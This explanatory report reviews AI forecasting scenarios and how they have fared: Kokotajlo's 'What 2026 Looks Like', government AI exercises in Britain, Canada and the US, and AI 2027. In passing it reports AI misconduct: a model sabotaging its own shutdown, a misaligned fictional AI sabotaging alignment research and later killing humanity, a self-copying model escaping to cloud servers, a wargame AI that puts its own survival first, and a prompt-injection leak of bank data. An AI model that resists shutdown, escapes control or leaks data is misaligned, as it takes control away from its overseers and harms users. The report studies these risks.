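*What 2026 looks like* is the best-known AI scenario from before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted it in August 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. It had no players, referee or sponsor. It describes AI's progress and effects from 2022 to 2026, and readers can check much of it because it gives dates.

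### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the essay for an online workshop he and Katja Grace had organised that June for AI Impacts, a research group. According to *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), participants wrote short future histories, or "vignettes", criticised the implausible parts of each other's, and revised them. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each following year on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened as described. He thought most authors choose an ending first and arrange the story to reach it.

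Writing a scenario in chronological order makes the author explain how each situation follows from the one before, but it also carries early mistakes into later chapters. The length of time each chapter covers may also affect the pace. One reader suggested that an author who puts a certain amount of progress into each chapter would tell a slower story if each chapter covered two years instead of one.

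In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies replace GPT-3 in 2022 with models that also understand images, and tune them into chatbots that are fun but erratic. Programmers begin to build "bureaucracies", splitting a job such as buying a USB stick into several calls to a model. In 2023 the hype is intense. The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and their revenue covers that within about a year.

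In 2024 nobody trains a much bigger model, and the hype fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. New factories relieve a chip shortage. Propagandists use language models heavily, and political campaigns train some of them to shift people's opinions, before an election that Kamala Harris wins.

In the scenario's 2025, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Developers now focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps to see whether AIs will turn on people, but the results are so easy to cherry-pick that they persuade hardly anyone.

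In the scenario, AI assistants built with the Diplomacy technology do useful work by 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. Economic growth hasn't visibly sped up. The internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

### Marking the first three years

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, published by a LessWrong user in February 2025, covers the chapters for 2022 to 2024. The evaluator listed everything that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction, however vague, including "The hype is building" for 2022. The evaluator then scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty.

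| Year | Claims | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **35** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The last row here sums the yearly figures because the evaluator's own total row, which gives 8 ambiguous claims and 6 wrong ones, doesn't match them. By this count, 54% of the claims were correct and 20% were wrong. The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for years further from when the scenario was written.

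These marks are rough, because the evaluator spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Several marks changed after comments from Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's who didn't review every claim carefully.

Another grader could easily have given a different score. The evaluator thought the claim that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 was one of the most impressive in the essay. Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. She listed the same claim among the things that didn't happen, because companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed.

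The difficulty marks help to show how far ahead of other people he was. The average mark for correctness was 1.43. The evaluator also multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty, and the average of those products was 3.37. Dividing one by the other gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by the marks they earned:

$$\frac{3.37}{1.43} \approx 2.4.$$

On the evaluator's difficulty scale, 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means speculative but in line with trends. So Kokotajlo's score came largely from claims that a well-informed person could have made by following the trends of 2021. Every claim that the evaluator marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The calculation may be unfair to Kokotajlo, because the evaluator judged difficulty in 2025, when chatbots were everywhere, and hindsight bias may have lowered the ratings.

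A hit rate of 54% means little unless we know what kinds of claims were scored. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that scores its own predictions, counts 31 hits among the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, or 53%. Those predictions covered only the year ahead, but most were about events that are unlikely in any given year, such as a particular takeover falling through.

### Right about agents, wrong about how they would arrive

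Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what people would do next with the technology they had. He reasoned that once a model could predict text well, developers would train it to write text well, which would produce a chatbot. They would then let it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and later have several models call on each other and check each other's work. Developers took all these steps, in roughly this order. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length in text, in September 2024, and AI agents became a major product in 2025. Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get the years so nearly right.

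He also foresaw that the United States would restrict China's access to chips, although he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. His claim about revenue held up too. Collier points out that OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023.

"What 2026 Looks Like" was wrong about chip factories. The evaluator found seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, none of them able to make the most advanced chips, and the shortage got worse. Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo thinks this is a myth, and replied that he had, if anything, underestimated how quickly AI would spread. He has a point about chatbots, which more than a billion people now use, but software spreads much faster than anyone can build a factory, so his reply doesn't answer Collier's question.

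His account of how agents would arrive was also wrong. Cicero, an AI system from Meta, reached the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, three years earlier than in the essay. Its opponents didn't know it was an AI, and Kokotajlo suspects they could have talked it into giving up its position if they had known. Cicero didn't lead to useful assistants, which companies built by training language models on mathematics, coding and web research.

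Because each chapter builds on the last, this mistake carried over into the 2026 chapter, where assistants chat with users while playing video games with them. Kokotajlo says he should have done some rough calculations first. Running a model that processes video in real time is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little money.

The essay would have been a good guide to when to prepare for AI agents, but it might have misled an investor into buying a games company.

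### The propaganda that failed to appear

Kokotajlo's biggest error was about AI propaganda. In the essay, fear of censorship and manipulation has led religious conservatives to set up their own email service, social network and payment system by 2026. Nothing on that scale has happened. Elon Musk bought Twitter, Donald Trump launched Truth Social, and some left-wing users moved from Twitter to Bluesky, though many stayed. None of these changes needed AI. Kokotajlo accepts that the prediction failed.

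Many people shared his fear of AI propaganda. Brundage and his colleagues had worried about it in 2018. In a short vignette on the workshop's page, AI-written ideologies divide society until neighbours fight small civil wars. Like the national security scenarios described in the European Environment Agency's review, "What 2026 Looks Like" extended an existing concern into the future.

The forecast missed partly because politics changed. In 2021 Kokotajlo thought many technology companies were moderating content in ways that favoured the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to leave their platforms in response. Instead, that kind of moderation became less popular and some of the companies moved towards Trump, so conservatives had much less reason to leave.

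Persuasion was probably harder than he expected. To train a model to change people's opinions, a company has to find out whether each user's opinion has changed soon enough to use the answer in training. Collier adds that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many political questions, apparently because they learn from similar text. She thinks xAI has had only limited success in giving its Grok model different politics.

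Kokotajlo used to attribute the miss to governments and campaigns being slow to use AI for these purposes, but he is no longer sure they were slow. He thinks the effect might be as large as he depicted without anyone realising it, or so small that it hardly matters. The people who run fake accounts don't publish their results, and the platforms keep their data private. A company that wanted to influence its users would avoid obviously slanted answers, so reading a model's answers wouldn't reveal much.

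This uncertainty applies only to the claim about hidden influence. A separate internet for conservatives would be easy to see, and none exists, so that part of the prediction was wrong. Researchers could test part of the influence claim by paying volunteers to use different chatbots for six months and surveying their political views before and after. That would still miss the fake accounts on social media. The claim would be easier to test if Kokotajlo had written down in 2021 how much influence he expected and how someone might measure it.

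### A new question and a missing chapter

Kokotajlo also values the essay for raising questions he wouldn't otherwise have thought of. When he reached 2026, he had to work out what would happen once millions of people were asking chatbots about their feelings. He expected that companies would first train the chatbots to deny having any, but that users would find this dull and the resulting market pressure would lead to more interesting answers. He called the result "chatbot class consciousness".

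In October 2023 Kokotajlo reversed this forecast, saying he now expected a few large companies to control the best models and stop them from discussing the subject. By 2026 he thought the original version had been partly right, since the early denials hadn't lasted and companies were trying out different personalities for their models. Collier replied that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have acted out of conviction rather than in response to the market, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. Even so, he had asked a good question more than a year before most people had talked to a chatbot of this kind. The only evidence that writing the scenario led him to the question is his own account, and he may well have thought of it anyway once ChatGPT came out.

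There is less sign that readers learned much. The essay stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo left out his draft of 2027, in which AI takes over the world. In Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an interview from April 2025, he said he had "chickened out" because events in the story had become so confusing. In a note written around the end of 2022, he complained that many readers who thought advanced AI was at least twenty years away had found the story about right. They hadn't noticed that the AI abilities it described for 2026 would, in his view, be strong evidence that a takeover was close. If he is right about them, they accepted the story without changing their view of the future.

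Cutting the 2027 chapter also helped his reputation for accuracy, because the published essay contains only the less extreme part of what he expected. Nobody can score that chapter yet, but its timeline looks early even by his own estimates. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028.

### What readers did with it before it came true

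In the first year or so, the essay mostly prompted discussion. Some readers posted predictions underneath it, as Kokotajlo had hoped, and a newsletter for AI safety researchers covered it within a week. He later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found it helpful and about right. It can't have surprised them much, so it had more to offer people outside the AI companies, few of whom read LessWrong in 2021.

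The essay's most important result may have been Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, which he joined in 2022, according to Fortune (2024). He told the Senate that forecasting the future of AI had been part of his work there. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who works with Kokotajlo, implies that OpenAI hired him because of the essay. This is plausible, but he was already working on AI forecasting, and OpenAI might have hired him anyway. No public document connects the essay to any decision OpenAI made. The job may even have reduced the essay's influence for a while. Alexander says that it limited what Kokotajlo could publish and that the promised sequel never appeared while he was there. Kokotajlo quit in April 2024.

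Clearer signs of influence appeared after much of the story had come true. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* forwards in the same way and listed "previous forecasting successes" among their sources. CFG, a European think tank, discusses *What 2026 Looks Like* in its AI scenario project alongside Shell's energy scenarios and the social and economic pathways that climate researchers use.

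### The stories nobody remembers

Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing some exceptions, and had done so two years before ChatGPT. The essay actually appeared just under sixteen months before ChatGPT. When Alexander praised it again in the interview with Patel, Kokotajlo said the praise was overdone and that the essay had got "a bunch of stuff wrong".

People talk about this essay because it turned out well, but it was one of many AI scenarios. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) reports two small workshops and a collection of stories, with no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* is a wider list that includes mainstream fiction and other stories about the future of AI.

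A 2021 vignette by Katja, evidently Katja Grace, describes a talking disk called Pepi that becomes a craze in 2025. It looks like a decorative hockey puck, and people carry it everywhere so that it can watch, listen and make suggestions. Pepi's makers train it on human conversation, then reward it for saying things people are glad to hear, and they use thousands of other AI systems to watch it for signs of treachery. No such gadget caught on in 2025, but developers do now train chatbots on people's approval and use AI to monitor AI. If talking disks had become popular, people might be praising this vignette instead of "What 2026 Looks Like".

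Luck can produce an impressive story if enough people write one. Suppose thirty people each write a five-year scenario, and each has a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

Most of Kokotajlo's correct technical predictions follow from a single line of reasoning about what developers would do next, so luck probably isn't the main explanation. But other people could reason that way too. In a comment that hardly anyone remembers, a reader who had spent half an hour on predictions expected models to be able to pass the multistate bar exam, a test for American lawyers, in 2023. GPT-4 passed it that March.

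Kokotajlo also wrote at a time when bold forecasts were likely to do well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated it. If progress after 2021 was also faster than most people expected, anyone who predicted fast progress would look insightful now, whatever their reasons.

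Other bold forecasts turned out to be wrong, though. *2025 in AI predictions* grades many people's forecasts for that year and lists several that were too optimistic. One person expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%. Kokotajlo's next scenario is a better test of his skill than this one, because readers had singled him out before they knew how the next one would turn out.

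## Government exercises in Britain, Canada and the United States, 2023 to 2025

Kokotajlo wrote for the public, and nobody in government had to respond. In 2023 governments began running their own AI exercises, with two different aims. British and Canadian officials explored several ways AI might change the world by 2030 and asked what each would mean for policy. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, brought together people who would respond to an attack on an AI system so they could practise doing it.

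Exercises that explore possible futures can reveal a problem that no department is responsible for yet, but participants can leave without changing anything. An official who spends a day imagining rival superintelligent machines may learn a great deal and still not know whom to call when a company reports a stolen model. Exercises that rehearse a task reveal specific gaps, as Exercise Cygnus did for pandemic flu, but only in the task the organisers chose, and officials who know whom to call about a stolen model may never have thought about superintelligent machines.

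### Five British worlds for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and civil servants, wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. It hurriedly consulted more than 70 experts. It thanked contributors to a companion paper for working "often with unreasonable deadlines", and warned in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) that it might have missed some evidence or points of view because it worked so quickly. That report is dated January 2024, but GO-Science didn't publish it until April 2025.

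The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They gave each heading two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes $2^5 = 32$ possible worlds. They then compared the outcomes in pairs and threw out worlds that contained an implausible pair. Each pair appears in $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 worlds, so rejecting one pair can remove a quarter of them. Thirteen worlds survived, and experts voted for the five that GO-Science turned into stories. GO-Science scored each of the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high) under every heading.

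| World | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release powerful autonomous agents. Misuse and accidents do serious harm, alongside scientific breakthroughs. | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Businesses automate jobs with capable but narrow systems that technology companies control. The public turns against AI. | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
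| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. Tools made for misuse spread, and the authorities can't keep up. | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general systems spread quickly through the economy and daily life. One may be too general for anyone to test it for every use. | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected. Investors look elsewhere, and use is patchy. | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

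GO-Science deliberately put problems in all five worlds and left out any world that was largely benign. It also assumed no new action by the British government, so that officials could test their own ideas against each world. This approach makes sense for testing policies, but it weakens the report's findings about public opinion. In a small study that GO-Science commissioned, participants ranked safety above capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits, but the study was based on the same five worlds, which GO-Science had chosen for their difficulties.

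On capability, events have run ahead of even the boldest world. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", agents that can plan and finish long tasks by themselves arrive in the late 2020s. By February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%, according to measurements by the research group METR cited in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated set of scenarios. In March 2024 the figure had been about four minutes. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling every

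$$\frac{23}{\log_2 180} \approx 3.1 \text{ months}.$$

AI does unusually well at software because a computer can check the results. Even so, "AI Disappoints" already looks wrong about capability. GO-Science has replaced it with "Slow Burn", in which AI still improves substantially by 2030.

The agents came from big companies, so "Knife's Edge" was more accurate about who would control the best systems. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was partly right about one mechanism. In that scenario, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and open-source developers who can't get enough of them learn to build systems that need fewer. No such conflict happened, but American export limits made the best chips scarce in China, and DeepSeek trained its open model, R1, at a fraction of the cost of its Western rivals.

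The evidence for the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is mixed. Entry-level hiring has slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI, but GO-Science says there is little robust evidence that AI is the cause. Only about one in four British firms uses AI, and those that do mostly use general systems rather than the narrow tools in the scenario.

GO-Science's most instructive miss was that none of its five worlds combined wide use of AI with poor safety. The experts of 2023 thought that people and businesses were unlikely to trust systems with safety problems, so the two least safe worlds scored only 2 and 3 for use. But ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and that same year testers found a leading model sabotaging its own shutdown. In its 2026 update, GO-Science concedes that many people may use insecure systems anyway, and it adds a "Take-Off" world that scores 4 for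 adoption and 1 for security.

### Who used the British scenarios?

GO-Science says that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely to test policies and that the scenarios are "in regular demand", but it doesn't name any policy that changed as a result. Its one worked example, from the Department of Health and Social Care, draws on "Augmented Growth", a scenario that GO-Science added in 2026, so the example isn't evidence about the 2023 scenarios.

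Health officials kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI and dropped the two slower ones. They assumed advanced AI would arrive, and wanted to examine how to deploy and govern it in health and care and whether Britain would gain from it. Dropping two scenarios saved work but gave up some of the range that scenarios are supposed to provide. Dutch water planners made a similar trade-off with their climate scenarios. The officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used the transcripts to refine the scenarios. The stated purpose was to find actions that would work in several futures, but the published account lists none.

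The best-documented use of the 2023 scenarios is the 2026 update. An annex traces each new scenario to an old one and explains the changes. For example, "Transformation Economy" grew out of "AI Disrupts the Workforce", and its score for adoption rose from 3 to 5 because job losses on the scale it describes would require a great many firms to adopt AI. Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to the workshops. This is real further work, and GO-Science deserves credit for publishing its corrections. But an organiser building on its own exercise is much weaker evidence of influence than a transport or defence policy that changed because it failed in one of the five scenarios.

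### From possible worlds to a list of abilities

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that such scenarios remain underused because nobody turns them into statements of what government must be able to do. They assert this underuse without measuring it, though the thin British record is consistent with their explanation. They propose an approach from defence and emergency planning, in which planners ask which abilities would help in many different disasters instead of trying to guess which disaster is most likely.

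The researchers began by building a library of scenarios covering four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers, choosing the most severe if several fit. This would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. Sorting scenarios this way is meant to stop the library from overrepresenting some kinds without anyone noticing. In an earlier American exercise of this sort, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

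The researchers then list 65 abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. In one example, an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To stop it, a government would have to detect it, know which agency was in charge, and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down.

The researchers then rate every ability against every scenario. They ask whether the scenario creates a need for the ability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If the ability is needed, they also score from 1 to 3 how effective it would be and how much harm using it would cause.

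The last step is to choose a scoring rule and add up the points. Under the "no-regret" rule, an ability gets a point for each scenario where it is needed, would be at least partly effective and would not do severe harm. A government that cares most about the worst cases can apply a different rule to the same ratings, so people who disagree about priorities can still use the same table.

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and they call the results illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every scoring rule. The exception was the rule that counts only abilities strong enough to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions scored 0.04 (about one scenario in 28) and containing AI systems already in use scored 0.32 (about nine in 28). Crises involving loss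 of control were the most demanding, and some needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber threats.

The high ranking of coordination may partly reflect how broadly the researchers defined it. Mobilising institutions helps a little in almost any emergency, and the score of 0.04 suggests that it rarely helps decisively. The same small team built the library and did the ratings, so its assumptions affect both. If the library has more scenarios of one type, abilities suited to that type score higher, even though nobody has said that type is more likely.

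Still, unlike a story about 2030, the procedure ends with an ability that somebody can take responsibility for, pay for and test. Britain could add such abilities to its 23 national capabilities for responding to emergencies, all of which the government assessed in 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no body is responsible for working out the equivalent capabilities for AI. One of their cheapest proposals is to name, in advance, the institution that would lead in each kind of AI crisis.

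### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives, spent a day in Ottawa discussing how AI might affect national security by 2030. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI built the scenarios by combining five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. The organisers selected five of the 30 combinations.

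In "AI Stall", capabilities barely improve, but today's AI spreads through the economy and helps criminals and terrorists. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people at a growing share of computer work, and nobody knows whether its abilities are about to increase sharply. The other three worlds contain superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In "Hypercompetition", rivals each control a superintelligence and may unintentionally start a catastrophic war. In "Hyperpower", a single company or government controls the only superintelligence and could impose a permanent tyranny. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, and it disempowers or destroys humanity.

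The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. This follows almost directly from the organisers' decision to favour extreme worlds, on the grounds that governments neglect them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue, without relying on the workshop, that even a 5% chance of such systems within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That seems right, but it doesn't show which plan governments should fund.

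Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their recommendations into two lists. The "no regrets" list contains measures that would help in most worlds, such as stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and a shared system for monitoring AI incidents. The "necessary bets" are for particular worlds, and include an international ability to block superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. They say it may be necessary to implement both lists as soon as possible, at a cost they call relatively modest, although planners would normally keep the second in reserve. An agreement between rival powers to hold back superintelligence might well be worthwhile, but its cost is unlikely to be modest. Some of the bets also conflict. One bet for "AI Stall" is to remove regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while one for "Precarious Precipice" is to agree international limits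 on adoption.

There was little visible follow-up. The report came out on 6 February 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker, more than ten months after the workshop. Four days later, Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026). Its staff had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, so the workshop may have influenced the scenarios, but there is no apparent published link between the two projects.

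Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 was a bigger opportunity for the workshop to influence policy, but any effect is hard to see. Marijan argues in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, a commentary published by CIGI, that the strategy largely overlooks international and security matters. CIGI has an obvious interest in the subject, but Eom (2026), writing from outside CIGI, similarly argues in *AI for All, Security for Whom?* that the strategy contains language about security but is built like an industrial policy.

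The Privy Council Office also knew before the workshop that AI could advance suddenly, having warned in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) of unexpected jumps in capability and "moments of strategic surprise".

The exercise has had some use in public argument. In August a policy paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) cited it as a reason for Canada to plan for AGI. The paper said that the Privy Council Office co-hosted the exercise and that the exercise concluded governments must prepare now. The exercise's own report says that its opinions are those of its two authors and not necessarily those of all the participants. Readers of the policy paper could easily mistake a think tank's conclusion for the government's.

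### CISA's rehearsals and the playbook

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, shares warnings about cyberattacks with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In June 2024 the JCDC ran a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies worked through an imagined security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, dealt with an imagined incident in the financial sector. CISA counted about 150 participants across the two. It used the first exercise to work out what a playbook on AI incidents needed to cover and the second to refine the playbook, which it published on 14 January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

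In the playbook, CISA asks companies to tell it about attacks on AI systems, suspicious activity and newly discovered weaknesses. A checklist covers what to include, such as how the company noticed the problem, which systems it affected and how the company responded. The company also marks how widely CISA may share the information. CISA then analyses the report, warns others who may be at risk and helps to coordinate the response. All of this is voluntary, and the playbook creates no new legal duties.

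Suppose a bank finds that its customer-service assistant reveals account details to anyone who pastes in a certain paragraph. On its own, the bank can only switch the assistant off. If it sends CISA the paragraph and the version of the model, CISA can ask the developer who else uses that version and warn them without naming the bank. The playbook is less suited to a model that causes harm without an attacker, because it defines an incident mainly as a threat to the security of a system or its data. It would also help little in any of the Canadian worlds with superintelligence.

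There appears to be no public count of company reports made under the playbook, and no published account of anyone using it in an incident. That is weak evidence that it has not been used, since the arrangement depends on confidentiality. When Anthropic disclosed the Claude hacking campaign in November 2025, it said that it had coordinated with the authorities, but not whether anyone had used the playbook.

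Conditions for sharing information about threats got worse after January 2025. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. The 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such information lapsed at the end of September, and Congress revived it only temporarily in November. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and for adding AI to CISA's incident-response playbooks. But those playbooks were an older, general set written for federal agencies, so the plan is evidence of interest in the same problem, but not that anyone had taken up the lessons of the two exercises.

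CISA had already planned the playbook when it held the first exercise, so the playbook's existence is not evidence that anyone learned from the exercises. Particular passages could count as uptake, rather than only output, if CISA published drafts showing that players ran into a problem in June and that it changed the procedure as a result. Whether the playbook counts as uptake also depends on whose behaviour is in question. For CISA's own staff, it comes close to a working rule because it describes what CISA will do with a report, and a rule that came out of an exercise is uptake. CISA only invites companies to use the playbook, so uptake by a company starts when it copies the checklist into its own emergency plan, trains people to use it or sends in a report.

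Organisers tend to point to publications because they can promise a document before an exercise begins and deliver it whatever happens during the exercise. Evidence that the document was used has to come from someone who was free to ignore it. CISA could provide some of this evidence, without exposing any company, by publishing each year how many reports it received under the playbook and how long it took, on average, to warn others.

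## AI 2027, its grading and its influence

Eight days after the workshop in Ottawa, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which superintelligence arrives before the end of 2027. It reached far more people than any of the government exercises. It is also easier to check than most scenarios, because many of its predictions have dates and numbers.

### The story and its two endings

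In the 2025 chapters, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them. The leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. That summer China's leader begins to nationalise Chinese AI research and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. By the end of 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

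Eli Lifland, one of the authors, summarises the rest in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI takes over coding and then research, and each generation helps build a better one, until OpenBrain has superintelligence about a year later. Staff notice signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It seems to be sabotaging the research that might correct this. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

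In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing its AI without slowing down. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, spreads through government and builds robot factories. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. In both endings, the United States and China strike a deal, and China's AI is misaligned.

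AI 2027's authors thought the race ending was more likely, but they didn't believe every detail of it. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%. The authors had to choose some ending for the story, and he says any specific choice about an AI's goals was bound to be unlikely.

### Why the story kept its date

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues later wrote a complete version one period at a time, scrapped it and wrote another the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a lot to the story's success.

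The authors wrote the hopeful ending last and found it the harder one to write. They wanted humanity to survive even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't make the international politics of such a long delay believable. They settled for an ending in which the company gets lucky.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to exist, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The authors kept 2027, partly because moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. They could still defend it as roughly the most likely single year. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still have a later median because most of the remaining probability was spread over the following two decades. Readers took the title as the authors' central estimate, and in November 2025 the authors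 added a note to the website explaining the difference.

### Playing the AI

The team also runs a tabletop exercise that starts from the published story. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He played the AI, two others played the US president and his chief of staff, and another played the entire AI safety community.

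Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. A facilitator from the team guided the game, and AI improved at the pace in *AI 2027* whatever the players did. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. He then had to plan as a superintelligence, and he admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's.

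Because the pace was fixed in advance, the players could explore how people might respond to an intelligence explosion but could not learn whether one is coming. Dice rolls decided whether the first powerful AI would share human values, which is the most disputed question in the field, so a good or bad ending is little evidence of how likely that outcome is. Earlier games also informed *AI 2027*, and later games take their pace from it, so a later game that ends in a race is not independent evidence for the scenario's race ending.

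The AI 2027 team has used its wargames as evidence about what people would do. When a reader suggested strategies that characters in the story could have tried, a team member replied that none of this had happened in the wargames. He agreed that the strategies were plausible and said the players might have lacked imagination.

Adler claims in the title to have learned from the game, but this is one player's account, and the learning wasn't measured. Another player, who had also tried a different simulation lasting an hour and a half, thought it taught about as much as the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours. This player found it hard to trust either one because the facilitator had to make so many quick rulings.

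### Marking the chapters on 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people used the agent. Coding agents took off as predicted, though not particularly through workplace chat programs such as Slack.

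Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The long passage on how companies train their models was already true when AI 2027 was published in April 2025, as the authors admit. AI 2027 also predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024. xAI's Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", but the authors list this only as a potential counterexample, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had provoked and the Grok episode was partly provoked.

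The predictions with numbers are more informative.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue, as a yearly rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's head start on its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

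The closer race matters for the plot because a company with a two-month lead could pause for much less time than OpenBrain could before losing its lead. One reader asked how the authors could grade this prediction without saying which company was ahead.

### Turning a miss into a speed

The grading combines such results using a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A value of 1 means real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

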